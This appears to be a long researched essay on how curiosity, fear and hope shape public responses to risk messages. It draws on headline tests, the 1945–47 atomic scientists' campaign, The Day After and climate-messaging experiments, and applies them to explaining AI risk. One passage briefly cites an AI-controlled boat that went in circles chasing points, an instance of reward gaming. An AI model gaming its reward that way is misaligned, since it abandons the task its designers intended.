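Paul Silvia, an American psychologist, proposed in 2005 that interest is an emotion that depends on two quick judgments: that something seems new or complex, and that one feels able to understand it. A paper on quantum field theory would be new to almost everyone but would bore them because they could not follow it. A child's arithmetic book would bore most adults because nothing in it is new or complex to them. When people looked at calm and disturbing paintings, their interest in a picture was unrelated to how pleasant they found it.

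The second judgment resembles self-efficacy in fear research, since both are beliefs about what one can do. The gardener has to believe that she can get to the clinic, and the reader in Silvia's account has to believe that he can follow the explanation. If the gardener doesn't think she can get there, she is still frightened and may start telling herself that the leaflet exaggerates. A reader who doesn't think he can follow the explanation gets bored and does something else. An explainer who misjudges the difficulty therefore loses the reader's attention, but doesn't give him a reason to deny the danger.

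Silvia's account has no counterpart to response efficacy, because someone who understands a puzzle already has the understanding they wanted. This helps people who explain AI risk, since response efficacy is the weakest part of most AI warnings.

Some evidence supports the practical advice to write simply. In a survey experiment reported in *Reading dies in complexity*, 524 people chose which of ten headlines they would read. The odds of choosing a headline were 2.83 times as high when its wording was simple as when it was complex. People also paid closer attention to the simple texts. They may have done so because they felt more able to understand them, which would fit Silvia's theory, or just because simple headlines take less effort to read.

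### Curious people and unwelcome evidence

Curiosity has so far meant a passing state that starts with a question and ends with an answer. Some people are also generally more curious than others. In *Science Curiosity and Political Information Processing* (2017), Kahan, Landrum and colleagues built a scale to measure curiosity about science and asked whether such curiosity makes people more willing to look at evidence against their own political side.

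The legal scholar Dan Kahan wrote in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Science curiosity & climate change (de)polarization (new paper)* that people with low or moderate curiosity scores chose familiar evidence that supported their side's position, while highly curious people chose surprising evidence that challenged it. PBS reports that moderately curious liberal Democrats had a 44 percent chance of choosing a climate-sceptical story with a headline about surprising evidence of growing Antarctic ice.

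This is unusual, because people tend to prefer reading what they already agree with, and other kinds of scientific skill seem to make political bias worse. But the results only show which stories people chose. As PBS points out, they do not show whether reading those stories changed anyone's mind.

The scale also measures a trait people had before they saw the headlines. Kahan and colleagues did not make anyone more curious, so their experiment cannot show that a message could. Science-curious people may also differ from others in confidence, or in how much they care about politics, and those differences may explain some of their open-mindedness. To find out, researchers would have to make a random half of their participants curious about a question and then offer everyone unwelcome evidence on it. For now, the result is more useful for predicting an explainer's audience. Presenting AI risk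 as a puzzle will probably attract people who were already curious about science, and they may be easier to talk to than the public as a whole.

### Headlines at Upworthy

Students in a laboratory have little to do except answer the questions, but website readers can leave at any moment. The largest body of evidence about what keeps them there comes from Upworthy, an American publisher that reached about 50 million people a month in 2014. Its editors were known for headlines that withheld information. One early success was a video originally captioned "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family", which drew 17 million views after the founders changed the caption to "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got".

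Upworthy tested its headlines by showing each visitor one of several for the same story, chosen at random, and counting the clicks. The company later gave researchers its tests from January 2013 to April 2015. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests, which covered about 54,000 headlines and 2.8 million clicks. They used word lists to count positive, negative and emotional words.

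| Change in the headline | Effect on clicks |
|---|---|
| One more negative word | up 2.3% |
| One more positive word | down 1.0% |
| More words of sadness | up 0.7% |
| More words of joy | down 0.9% |
| More words of fear | down 0.7% |
| More words of anger | no clear effect |

The first two figures are for a headline of average length, about 15 words. The others are for an increase of one standard deviation in the share of such words. All of them are relative to a low average click rate of 1.39 percent, so one more negative word brought in about three extra people per 10,000 visitors.

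Robertson and colleagues had predicted that words of fear would attract clicks, but they found the opposite. Earlier studies had linked fear and anger to sharing, and Robertson and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because people click in private but share in public, where they have a reputation to keep up. A communicator who judges a frightening post by its shares might therefore overestimate how many people wanted to read it. However, a word list is a crude measure of fear, because a headline can frighten people without containing any word for it. Upworthy also presented itself as a source of positive news, so its readers may have disliked being frightened.

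The tests randomly assigned whole headlines rather than individual words, and an editor who wrote a gloomier version of a headline usually changed other things too. The 2.3 percent is therefore the average difference between gloomier and brighter headlines, after adjusting for length, complexity and a few other features, rather than the effect of adding a word like "awful".

Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025), in *When curiosity gaps backfire*, used the same archive to study how much a headline should hold back. Of nine earlier results on curiosity headlines, two favoured them, three favoured plain summaries, and four showed no difference. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias suspected that the results differed because researchers had sorted headlines into two categories, although the theory is about degrees. They scored each headline for concreteness, the extent to which its words refer to things one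 can perceive. On the word scale they used, "tomato" scores 5, the maximum, and "idea" scores 1.62. Their automatic scores for whole headlines correlated at 0.61 with human readers' judgments.

In 8,977 headline tests at Upworthy, whether a more concrete headline drew more clicks depended on how concrete the competing headlines were. In the tests with the vaguest headlines, a model predicts that 0.91 percent of visitors would click on a fairly concrete headline and 0.86 percent on a vaguer one. In the tests with the most concrete headlines, it predicts 1.06 percent for the more concrete headline and 1.17 percent for the vaguer one. So a headline can withhold too much, as Loewenstein's theory implies, but this was the less common mistake at Upworthy. Only 8.7 percent of the tests fell in the range where a more concrete headline did better, while 50.9 percent fell in the range where it did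 worse. Upworthy was known for teasing headlines, so its visitors may have liked them more than most readers do.

The study supports the theory only indirectly. The size of a gap depends on what the reader already knows, and Aubin Le Quéré and Matias had no information about that. They measured how vague the words were and assumed that vaguer words leave a larger gap on average.

A click shows that the wording made someone open the story at that moment. This is good evidence about attention, but it provides very little evidence about the other things a communicator may want. The archive holds only totals for each headline, so researchers can't tell from it whether a visitor finished the story, believed it, or trusted Upworthy afterward. Robertson and colleagues also warn that a preference for negative headlines doesn't mean people felt worse while reading them. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias leave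 it to later research to connect clicks with acts such as signing a petition or giving money.

Upworthy's late headlines got far fewer clicks than its early ones, which hints at the longer-run effect of teasing headlines. Robertson and colleagues estimate that moving one standard deviation later in the period lowered the odds of a click by about 27 percent, a far larger effect than any in the table. They think readers had got used to the style, though the audience or the stories may also have changed. For a writer who plans to keep teasing the same readers, this possible fatigue is a bigger concern than the choice of adjectives.

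### When danger is the attraction

Fear and curiosity are hardest to tell apart when people want to know about something because it is dangerous. Psychologists call this morbid curiosity. Suzanne Oosterwijk gave people a choice of pictures and found that they preferred social scenes of death, violence or harm, such as war, to neutral ones, but did not prefer close-ups of injuries. Coltan Scrivner, who built a scale to measure morbid curiosity, treats it as a motive to learn about threats, one that people can satisfy safely with a horror film or a book about a murderer.

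Human extinction is an obvious subject for morbid curiosity. A video about how an AI system might kill everyone could draw a large audience, with some viewers alarmed and others enjoying themselves. Neither the number of views nor the wording of the message would show how many were in each group. A morbidly curious viewer wants the description of harm for its own sake and may turn the video off when the advice begins.

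People sometimes avoid learning about a danger. Many choose not to find out whether they have HIV, even when the test is free, as Frede and colleagues mention. The same person might happily watch a documentary about an epidemic. The difference is probably that the test result is about them and could be bad news they have to live with. If so, a message that makes AI risk feel personal, as the fear research recommends, may put off some people who would be fascinated by the same danger at a distance. This is a guess based on two separate lines of research, and an experiment could test it by varying only how close the danger seems to the viewer.

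### After the answer

The main objection to using curiosity to tell people about a risk is that it ends when they get the answer. Loewenstein listed transience among curiosity's characteristics, along with a tendency to disappoint when satisfied. People may find out why the boat went in circles, feel that the matter is closed, and never think about AI again. A puzzle also contains no advice about what to do. Everything that people did out of curiosity in these experiments, whether they spent tokens, waited, read chapters or clicked, was a way of getting information. Wanting to know more about a problem gives nobody a direct reason to write to a representative.

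The best reply to the first half of the objection comes from the same theory. New knowledge also raises how much people want to know, so a good answer can open a new gap while closing the old one. Someone who learns that the boat was chasing points may ask what the researchers should have rewarded, and then how anyone could write down a score for being a good assistant. Trivia questions cannot show whether people keep asking in this way, because an answer about the violin doesn't lead to another question. The alignment problem has no agreed solution, so a person who keeps asking will not run out of questions, and may eventually do research on it. The objection is therefore much weaker when applied to recruitment. It is also unclear how long the effects of fear last, since most experiments on it measured people's responses on the same day.

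To prompt action, a communicator can add advice to a puzzle, and people who have understood a problem may be better at judging whether the advice makes sense. But the evidence for adding advice comes from people who were already frightened, in whom information about efficacy raised intentions and behaviour by 0.79. Frightened people have an urgent reason to want a way out that curious people lack, so the same advice might do much less after a puzzle. Neither the trivia experiments nor the headline tests included advice, so they can't show how much less.

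## Nuclear weapons: the scientists' warnings of 1945 to 1947 and The Day After

In the autumn of 1945, some of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb began trying to frighten the American public about a danger that, unlike those in the tetanus and dental hygiene experiments, nobody could avert alone. In 1983 a television film, *The Day After*, showed about 100 million Americans what a nuclear attack would do to Kansas and Missouri. Researchers surveyed the public before and after the film, so its effects are easier to judge than those of the scientists' campaign, for which most of the evidence is letters, articles and participants' verdicts.

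### The scientists' campaign

The campaigners had worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that produced the bomb. When the war ended, the government's first instinct was to protect the bomb's "secret", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Revisiting One World or None* (2007). The scientists thought there was no secret, because any technically advanced country with enough resources could build a bomb. They also thought no defence would ever be good enough once a single aircraft could destroy a city. They founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon grew into the Federation of American Scientists, and similar groups formed in Chicago and Los Alamos.

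The scientists wanted countries to put atomic energy under international control. In 1946 they supported the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, under which an international agency would take charge of uranium and the plants that could turn it into bombs. A country would break the rules just by opening its own uranium mine, long before it had a weapon.

The historian Paul Boyer covered these years in *By the bomb's early light* and returned to the scientists' campaign in an essay in *Fallout* (1998). He describes their use of fear as deliberate. Hiroshima had already frightened Americans, and the scientists meant to sustain and strengthen that fear because they expected it to lead to mass demand for abolishing atomic weapons.

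Harold Urey, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, was the most candid. His article "I'm a Frightened Man" in *Collier's* magazine in January 1946 began, "I write this to frighten you." He added that all the scientists he knew were frightened too, for themselves and for the reader. Willy Higinbotham, the Federation's first chairman, told readers of the *New York Times Magazine* that if war came, "you, your house, or your business may disappear in the next second." A Chicago radio programme described an atomic attack on the city, after which troops closed it and nobody tried to bury the dead.

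The scientists' warnings stressed both how severe the danger was and that it threatened people's own cities and homes. Later experiments associated messages that stressed both with larger effects. According to Boyer, the speeches, articles and broadcasts also always ended by asking for support for international control, so they were complete fear appeals, with both a threat and a way to respond to it.

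The scientists offered information as well as warnings. People wanted to know how the bomb worked and what it would mean, and the Federation's answer was *One World or None* (1946), a one-dollar paperback edited by Masters and Way that sold 100,000 copies. Time's *World War III Preview* called it a "calm, hair-raising warning" and highlighted its estimate that one bomb above Manhattan would kill 300,000 people. But the book also had a chapter on the physics by Eugene Wigner and one by the astronomer Harlow Shapley called "It's an old story with the stars". Hiroshima had opened an enormous information gap, and some buyers probably wanted to close it, so fear can't explain all the sales.

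The campaign's speakers treated the science as secondary. The office manager of the Chicago group advised one speaker, "Scare them a little, and incidentally give them some scientific background."

### Two requests to the same public

The scientists' second request concerned the May-Johnson bill, which would have imposed strict secrecy on atomic research, with up to ten years in prison for offenders. The American Physical Society describes an unprecedented public relations campaign against the bill and heavy lobbying in Washington. The scientists argued for civilian control and for international control of weapons, and against secrecy that would damage research.

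The public generally took the scientists' side, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The act set up a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Boyer says the act created only the appearance of civilian control, but even that was more than the scientists achieved on international control, which was practically nothing.

Thousands of Americans studied the Acheson-Lilienthal report, debated it, and wrote to newspapers and their representatives, so lack of public effort doesn't explain the difference. A letter to a congressman could help defeat a bill, but it could not make the Soviet government accept foreign control of its uranium. In the terms of fear research, self-efficacy was high for both requests, but response efficacy was much lower for international control. The two requests differed in other ways too, and the scientists lobbied Congress in person, so comparing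 these two cases can't establish that response efficacy explains the difference. The comparison does fit the finding that belief in the remedy matters a great deal once people are frightened.

### The government's hopeful atom

President Truman and his officials emphasized the atom's promise over its dangers. When Truman announced the Hiroshima bombing, he did not mention the death toll or radiation, and he praised "the greatest achievement of organized science in history". That October he told Congress that atomic energy might one day prove more revolutionary than the wheel. At a county fair in Missouri, he predicted the happiest world "that the sun has ever shone upon".

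David Lilienthal, who had helped to write the plan for international control, became the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission and the main promoter of peaceful atomic energy. He told one group of high school graduates that the sun was a huge atomic-energy factory, and promised another group "one of the blessed periods of all human history". At the commission's suggestion, Truman telegraphed a cancer conference in 1947 to offer scientists all over the world radioactive isotopes for their research. The isotopes were a real benefit, but most of the rest was a forecast. It lacked the advice that belongs in a hope appeal, because listeners could do nothing except wait. Boyer says that Lilienthal thought it an achievement just to turn people's minds from bombs to peaceful uses, whatever the actual prospects.

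In 1947 Lilienthal also attacked the scientists' approach directly, complaining that Americans had heard almost nothing but horror stories for two years and calling fear "an unreliable ally". He had an interest in saying so, but others agreed with him. The physicist Niels Bohr, who had written the foreword to *One World or None*, wanted more emphasis on what countries could achieve by cooperating. The critic Lewis Mumford thought people were listening less as the warnings grew louder: "The louder they shout to us, the more inaudible their voices become."

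### Where the fear went

By 1947 the effort for international control had failed, and many of the scientists, worn out by speaking and writing, were drifting away from politics. In January 1950, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test, Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb, and the public overwhelmingly supported him.

Boyer thinks the scientists helped bring this about. He cites Eugene Rabinowitch, himself a prominent campaigner, who concluded in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in January 1951 that the campaign had been worse than a failure. Rabinowitch wrote that Americans were "half-educated" because they had learned how terrible the bomb was without learning that diplomacy was the best way out. The scientists, he wrote, had "frightened many into abject fear or blind hatred".

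The scientists had persuaded people that the danger was enormous and that there was no defence. When the remedy they recommended disappeared, the danger remained, and people looked for another remedy. The American government could build a bigger bomb without Moscow's consent, which was a great advantage over a treaty. Supporters of the hydrogen bomb were trying to control the danger, by a method the scientists hated, rather than avoiding the subject or denying the danger as people do in fear control.

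Urey's views show that fear does little to commit a person to one remedy. *Time* reported that in his chapter of *One World or None*, he predicted that an atomic arms race would bring secrecy, military rule and secret police hunting for spies. According to a paraphrase in *An Open Letter to Dr. Harold C. Urey* (1946), written in protest, he wrote later in 1946 that the United States might have to wage a war of world conquest to stop other nations from developing atomic weapons. If the paraphrase is fair, Urey had considered both world government and world war as ways to be safe.

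### Would international control have failed anyway?

The plan for international control probably would have failed anyway. It needed Soviet consent, which American magazine articles could not win. In 1950 the physicist Edward Teller thought it foolish to hope for control while the Soviet regime lasted, according to *Notes for Chapter Nine*, the source notes to Brotherhood of the Bomb, a history of the bomb's makers. The plan also faced powerful American opposition that did not depend on how scientists talked to the public. According to the same notes, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, was planning for lasting American supremacy through a monopoly of raw materials.

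The public's wish to stay ahead also seems to predate most of the campaign. Time's *Heads Up*, from soon after the bombings, already described American opinion as "stridently" against giving up the lead in bomb production. Officials, too, were inclined to secrecy from the start. So the scientists may only have failed to change these attitudes, rather than created them.

The claim that their fear campaign produced support for the hydrogen bomb is harder to judge. Boyer also gives other causes, including Soviet policy and the anti-Communist hysteria of the time. The Soviet test of 1949 would have alarmed even people who had never heard the scientists' warnings. Boyer's case rests on the order of events and on the word of a disappointed participant, and neither can show what Americans would have thought in 1950 if the scientists had kept quiet. The campaign may well have strengthened or prolonged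 the public's fear, but it is much less likely to have decided the policy.

The scientists could have addressed one weakness in their warnings. *One World or None* did not foresee the Cold War, and where it mentioned Russia at all, it generally did so with respect and not as a possible enemy. It therefore gave readers little help with the question they would soon care about most, which was what to do if the Soviet Union refused.

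### The Day After

Boyer thinks nearly every theme of the nuclear debate had appeared by 1950, and the arguments over *The Day After* support him. The film follows a doctor, a farming family and others around Kansas City before and after a nuclear attack. By the end, most of them are dead or dying. The director, Nicholas Meyer, said he wanted to "clobber sixty million people over the head".

*Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) says about 100 million people watched *The Day After* when it was broadcast on 20 November 1983, with 62 percent of the television sets in use tuned to it. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) puts the audience at over 80 million. By either figure, few fear messages have reached so many people at once.

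The film showed viewers a threat but gave them no advice. David Gergen, the White House communications director, complained that it depicted a nuclear war without addressing how to prevent one. The nuclear freeze movement, which wanted to halt the build-up of nuclear weapons, tried to supply the advice. Its members organized viewing parties and vigils, prepared discussion guides, and pressed for advertisements with local telephone numbers. One group, the 800-NUCLEAR Project, planned to buy advertising time during the film, but the network, ABC, refused to show its advertisement during the film or for 48 hours afterwards.

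Viewers who stayed with ABC heard first from the government instead. Straight after the film, the network interviewed Secretary of State George Shultz, who agreed that nuclear war was unacceptable and said that this was why the United States kept its weapons. He added that the administration wanted to reduce their number. As in 1950, the same fear could support a different remedy.

Both sides had expected a stronger reaction. Conservatives predicted hysteria, activists hoped for many recruits, and doctors in the freeze movement cleared their schedules for the next day to treat distraught viewers. The hotlines stayed mostly quiet. ABC received about 1,000 calls, roughly one for every 100,000 viewers, and most callers supported the film. Some viewers were very upset, including a ten-year-old girl who called a Washington station. Others were unimpressed, including a child who asked, "When is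 it supposed to be scary?"

### What the surveys found

Crossen and colleagues surveyed random samples of Americans by telephone on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after it. They found no transformation in views about arms or nuclear war. They also looked at contacts with the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups, and found no sign of a new movement. The one surprise was a rise in support for President Reagan, which they called a "rally-round-the-flag" effect. The film's critics had expected it to damage his policies. Shultz's appearance may have contributed to the rise, since some respondents could have seen it before they answered.

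The film also had little room to increase support for a freeze. According to Overpeck, polls in 1982 had already found that as many as eight in ten Americans favoured one, and that about as many doubted the Soviet Union would honour it. The film gave the doubters no reason to trust the Soviet Union.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, asked about more than policy and found much more change. They interviewed people at home two weeks before the film and again after it. In the second interviews, nuclear war was more on people's minds. They thought they were less likely to survive one and had less desire to, and their feelings about it were more passive. They also had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent it, but they were more likely to say they intended to do something against nuclear war, especially if they had watched the film.

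People's sense of efficacy fell while their intentions to act rose, which does not fit well with the theory that people act on a threat only when they feel able to do something about it. They may have felt they ought to act without expecting it to help, or the freeze groups may have given them something definite to join. But these were only intentions, and the contacts that Crossen and colleagues counted suggest that too few people acted on them for anyone to notice.

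The survey also cannot fully separate the film's effects from those of the publicity around it, because many of the changes appeared in people who had not watched. Schofield and Pavelchak concluded that weeks of controversy in newspapers and on television had contributed to the impact. This is plausible, though other news between the two interviews could also have affected everyone. Comparing viewers with non-viewers doesn't isolate the film's effects either, because people chose whether to watch. A dissertation, *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, found no effects of exposure to the film, but did find that people who felt more control over political events were more likely to watch it.

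The surveys disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Crossen and colleagues mainly asked whether people had changed their minds about policy, and found that they had not. Schofield and Pavelchak asked how often people thought about the subject and how it made them feel, and found that both had changed. The film drew attention to the issue for a while, as some activists wanted, but did not win converts. Six months later, a high school senior told the *New York Times* that nuclear weapons would be a major factor in their first vote, while another student said that his friends had tired of the film within days.

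### One viewer in the White House

The film may have had its greatest influence through Reagan, who wrote in his memoirs that it "left me greatly depressed" and more determined to prevent a nuclear war. Overpeck says the film showed Reagan that nobody could win one. Reagan was cooler about it in public, and said two days after the broadcast that there was nothing in the film that people didn't already know.

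Reagan's next actions are less clear evidence of a change. He ordered faster research on the Strategic Defense Initiative, his planned shield against missiles, but he had announced that programme in March, eight months before the broadcast. He kept placing new missiles in Europe. Overpeck finds no immediate effect on his foreign policy, and the American and Soviet governments did not return to arms talks for more than a year. By then Reagan had many other reasons to worry about war. Earlier in November 1983, for example, the Soviet military had nearly mistaken a NATO exercise for a first strike.

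There is good evidence that the film upset Reagan, but only weak evidence that it changed his policies. If anything, it seems to have made him keener on remedies he already favoured. A survey of viewers could not have detected this effect, which could easily have mattered more than a shift of a few points in the polls, because Reagan could order research and deploy missiles. But campaigners can't rely on reaching a viewer with that much power, or on him drawing the lesson they intend.

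### What the audience already knew

Americans in 1946 already knew that bombs destroy cities. They had just been through a world war, and the new weapon had destroyed two Japanese cities within days of each other. The scientists could describe the same thing happening to New York or Chicago. The audience for *The Day After* in 1983 had grown up with the subject. Boyer found that Americans over thirty, when asked about their nuclear memories, talked about Hiroshima, the Cuban missile crisis, sirens, fallout shelters and crouching under school desks. The film made a familiar danger vivid, which may be one reason it changed so few opinions.

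Scientists had a harder time when they warned of dangers that no one had experienced. In 1950 four of them warned that hydrogen bombs could poison the world with radiation and end the human race. Critics did not deny that the new bomb would be dreadful. According to Time's *Hydrogen Hysteria*, the kinder critics said that emotion had led the scientists to confuse the worst possibilities with the present situation, which was alarming enough. The article stressed the enormous difference between destroying a city and wiping out all life on earth. Time's *Cult of Doom* quoted at length a speech in which Lilienthal said that such talk only made Americans feel confused and helpless.

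Warnings about loss of control of AI are closer to that forecast than to Urey's article. No city has suffered the harm they describe, so a speaker can't ask listeners to imagine a known disaster happening where they live. The comparisons with nuclear war in recent open letters convey how severe the harm could be, but not how AI would cause it. Everyone in Urey's audience understood that an aeroplane could carry a bomb to Chicago, but someone who warns about AI first has to explain how a program could do something its makers didn't want, and why they might be unable to stop it.

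## Climate change: alarm, hope and a test in 63 countries

Climate change, like nuclear war, is a danger that nobody can avert alone. It has developed slowly, so campaigners have had decades to argue about how to describe it. *Wages of Fear* (McQueen, 2018) reports that many of them use fear, hoping to draw more attention to the issue, while critics call this fear-mongering and say it does more harm than good. According to *Can you picture it* (Troy, 2025), some psychologists warn that frightening messages make the problem look insurmountable, while others warn that people become complacent without a sense of threat.

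Conservationists have a similar dispute about endangered species. *Neither hope nor fear* reports that papers advocating optimism or pessimism in conservation far outnumber studies that test either. Climate researchers have done more testing. Their largest experiment included more than twice as many people as all 248 samples combined in the 2015 meta-analysis of fear appeals.

### Frightening pictures

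*Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009) is one of the best-known papers against using fear, with more than 1,200 citations in Scopus. Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole studied how people respond to images and icons of climate change. Frightening ones attracted attention but were generally poor at engaging people personally. The most engaging images were not frightening and had some connection to people's everyday concerns.

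This makes the result harder to interpret, because a picture of a far-off catastrophe is both frightening and remote. *Copenhagen conundrum* (2009), a blog post from the environmental institute ECI Oxford, argued that headlines predicting doom help to push an issue up the political agenda, but that most people block out or dismiss problems that seem distant or beyond their control. If that is right, a frightening picture of the viewer's own street might work better than one of a melting glacier. O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole also studied people's sense of engagement, which is not the same as what people go on to do.

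### Belief in a just world

In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer proposed a more specific reason why alarm might fail. They argued that many people need to believe the world is just, orderly and stable. News of a coming catastrophe threatens that belief, and people can protect it by deciding the catastrophe isn't real. Witte would call this fear control, but here it comes from a moral belief rather than a lack of efficacy.

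In the first experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, students rated statements such as "I believe that, by and large, people get what they deserve". They then read a news article that began with facts from the United Nations climate panel. Half read a version that ended with apocalyptic warnings, and the rest read one that ended with possible solutions, such as technology to reduce carbon emissions. According to a summary quoted by Blackman (2011), 97 students took part. The frightening version made students with a strong belief in a just world more sceptical about global warming, while the upbeat version made students less sceptical regardless of that belief.

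The second experiment, described in Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, tried to change the belief itself. Forty-five volunteers unscrambled sentences. Half got sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the rest got sentences that denied that justice prevails. A survey then measured their scepticism about climate change. Feinberg and Willer reported that both experiments supported their explanation.

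These experiments are small. About 48 students read each article, and only some of them believed strongly in a just world. The two articles differed in tone, but the upbeat one was also the only one to offer a remedy. No article combined apocalyptic warnings with solutions, which would be closer to a complete fear appeal. So the first experiment supports offering people a remedy at least as much as it supports sparing them the bad news.

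### Eleven messages

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven messages in one experiment on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Behavioural scientists had proposed the messages and reviewed one another's choices. Each person received one message at random or, in the control group, read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

The frightening message, which the researchers called "negative emotion", warned readers who worried about starving polar bears and rising seas that "you are barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". It included pictures and offered no remedy, so it counts as an appeal to fear alone. Before and after reading it, people rated how anxious, angry, hopeful or helpless they felt about climate change.

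Everyone then answered questions about their belief in climate change and their support for nine policies, such as carbon taxes and better public transport. They also said whether they would share a post about climate change on social media. Finally, they could do a dull task to have real trees planted. Each page showed 60 numbers, and people had to pick out those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Each completed page added one tree, up to eight, and people could stop at any time.

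| Outcome | Most effective message | Frightening message |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0 to 100) | Disasters close to home, up 2.3 points | No clear effect |
| Support for climate policies (0 to 100) | Letter to a future generation, up 2.6 points | No clear effect on average |
| Willingness to share a post | The frightening message, up 12.1% | Up 12.1% |
| Trees planted (0 to 8) | None did better than the control | Fewer than the control |

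The increase in sharing is large compared with the other effects and fairly precise, with a plausible range of 9.8 to 14.6 percent. The frightening message made even people who doubted climate change more willing to share. However, the post they agreed to share said that giving up meat and dairy for two out of three meals a day could cut food-related emissions by 60 percent, which is not a frightening message. The result therefore shows that alarmed people are more willing to pass on a tip, but it doesn't show that people like to spread alarming material.

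Although average policy support doesn't show it, the frightening message reduced support for climate policies among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate, up to about 65 on the scale. This bears on Feinberg and Willer's claim but isn't a replication, because Vlasceanu and colleagues sorted people by their belief in climate change rather than their belief in justice. The reduction was also in policy support. Average belief in climate change did not fall, although the subtitle of *Apocalypse Soon?* might lead one to expect that it would. But belief already averaged 85.7, so most people in the experiment were not the audience that worried Feinberg and Willer.

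The message about disasters close to home was also frightening. Americans, for example, read about a record heat wave and about hurricanes in Texas and Florida that had killed 232 people. They then wrote about what climate change would do to themselves, their families and their community. In the terms of fear research, this message stressed susceptibility, while the "terrors" message mostly stressed severity. The message about nearby disasters raised both belief and policy support, while the "terrors" message raised neither. This fits the 2015 meta-analysis, which found that severity alone has less effect. The writing exercise may also have contributed, since people have to think about a danger to describe it in their own words.

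None of the eleven messages was a curiosity appeal. In the closest one, people guessed what share of their compatriots considered climate change a global emergency and then saw the answer, 65 percent in the United States. It had no effect on belief, policy support or sharing. The researchers chose this message to correct a mistaken idea about other people's opinions, and they didn't measure whether anyone became curious, so the result is weak evidence of how well a real puzzle would work.

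Experts had trouble predicting these effects. Academics who forecast the American results did better than the general public on belief and policy support, but neither group accurately predicted the effects on tree planting.

### More sharing, fewer trees

Jay Van Bavel, who helped run the experiment, and Dominic Packer called the frightening message "the absolute worst for motivating action" in Resilience's *How to talk about climate change and the problem with doomerism* (2024). They concluded that critics were right to fear it would demoralize the public. On this account, someone who has just read about drowned cities sees no point in planting a tree. The same person may still see a point in sharing a post, because a post reaches other people and the problem needs many people to act. That would explain how one message could increase sharing and reduce effort.

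There are more mundane explanations. Sharing takes a moment, while working through eight pages of numbers to plant trees takes patience. The messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest to get through, and people who had already spent several minutes on a message may have wanted to finish the survey. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each message took, five messages appeared to increase tree planting, but the frightening one was not among them, and some of the negative effects remained.

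People might also have felt they had done enough once they agreed to share a post. Vlasceanu and colleagues found little support for this, since people who were willing to share planted more trees, whichever message they had read. But people who care a lot about the climate probably do more of both, which could hide a small drop in effort after sharing.

Later work casts more doubt on the claim that fear stops people from acting. Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2025) gave a second task to 3,055 people in six countries who had received the same messages as part of the same project. In each ten-second round, people could rest and earn a small donation, or earn a larger one by clicking on a set number of boxes. The number ranged from 50 to 95 percent of the most they had managed in a trial run. The donations went to a climate charity in half the rounds and to a charity that provides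 food in the other half. Working and resting took the same time, so people could not finish sooner by choosing one over the other.

People in the control group worked harder for food than for the climate. The frightening message removed that preference, shifting effort about 3 percent towards the climate charity. The message about disasters close to home shifted it slightly more, by 3.6 percent. The frightening message therefore seemed to increase effort in this task, although it had reduced effort in the other one.

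The second result is weak too. Cutler and colleagues compared eleven messages with the control group and applied the usual 5 percent threshold to each, so one or two could easily have passed it by chance. The frightening message passed only narrowly, and it had no clear effect when the researchers estimated each person's motivation with a mathematical model. They based their main conclusions on two other messages, one about disasters close to home. They also measured effort for the climate relative to effort for the food charity, so a message could score well by making people work less for the food charity. They excluded about half the people who reached the task, mostly for missing too many rounds.

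However, people who planted many trees were about equally motivated to work for the climate charity and the food charity. Cutler and colleagues suspect that the tree task measures a general tendency to finish tasks more than concern for the climate. If so, people may have planted fewer trees because a long and unpleasant text made them want to leave the survey.

Neither task can show whether alarm makes people more or less willing to do something difficult for the climate. The evidence about sharing is more useful. Sharing rose by 12 percent while belief and average policy support hardly changed, so a campaigner who sees a frightening post spread can't assume that it is persuading people.

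### Good news and complacency

If alarm has such mixed effects, campaigners might try good news. Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding tested that approach in *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (2016). Real good news was available, because global carbon emissions did not grow in 2014, for the first time in four decades. In the main experiment, 431 people read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in reducing emissions.

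Hornsey and Fielding found that the optimistic message made people feel less at risk and less distressed than the pessimistic one did. It also motivated them less to help reduce emissions, confirming critics' fear of complacency. Supporters of hopeful messages had expected good news to raise people's sense of efficacy, but it did not.

Feinberg and Willer's upbeat article worked better than their frightening one, which seems to contradict this finding, but they measured scepticism, while Hornsey and Fielding measured motivation. A reader who learns that engineers are working on a solution may find it easier both to admit that the problem exists and to leave it to the engineers. The good news also differed, since Feinberg and Willer's article described what technology could do and Hornsey and Fielding's described what had already been achieved.

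Neither message was a full hope appeal, because neither gave readers something to do. Truman's promises about the atom also gave people nothing to do. In Mindwise's *Does it help to hope (in the context of climate change)?*, researchers in Groningen argue for looking beyond hope and helping people solve problems by acting together.

One of the eleven messages in the 63-country experiment came close to this. It said there was still time to make a difference if people came together and demanded change. Its examples included the rescue of the ozone layer and protests in the American Midwest, after which five governors agreed to build a charging network for electric cars. The message makes a modest claim about response efficacy and attributes progress to public pressure, so readers have less reason to relax.

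The message raised belief in climate change even among people who doubted it, and raised policy support among people with moderate or high belief. These gains were small, no larger than the two or three points for the best messages. The message did not increase tree planting and made no clear difference to effort in Cutler and colleagues' task. But for a campaigner who wants a law, it looks like a safer choice than the frightening message, which reduced support among doubters.

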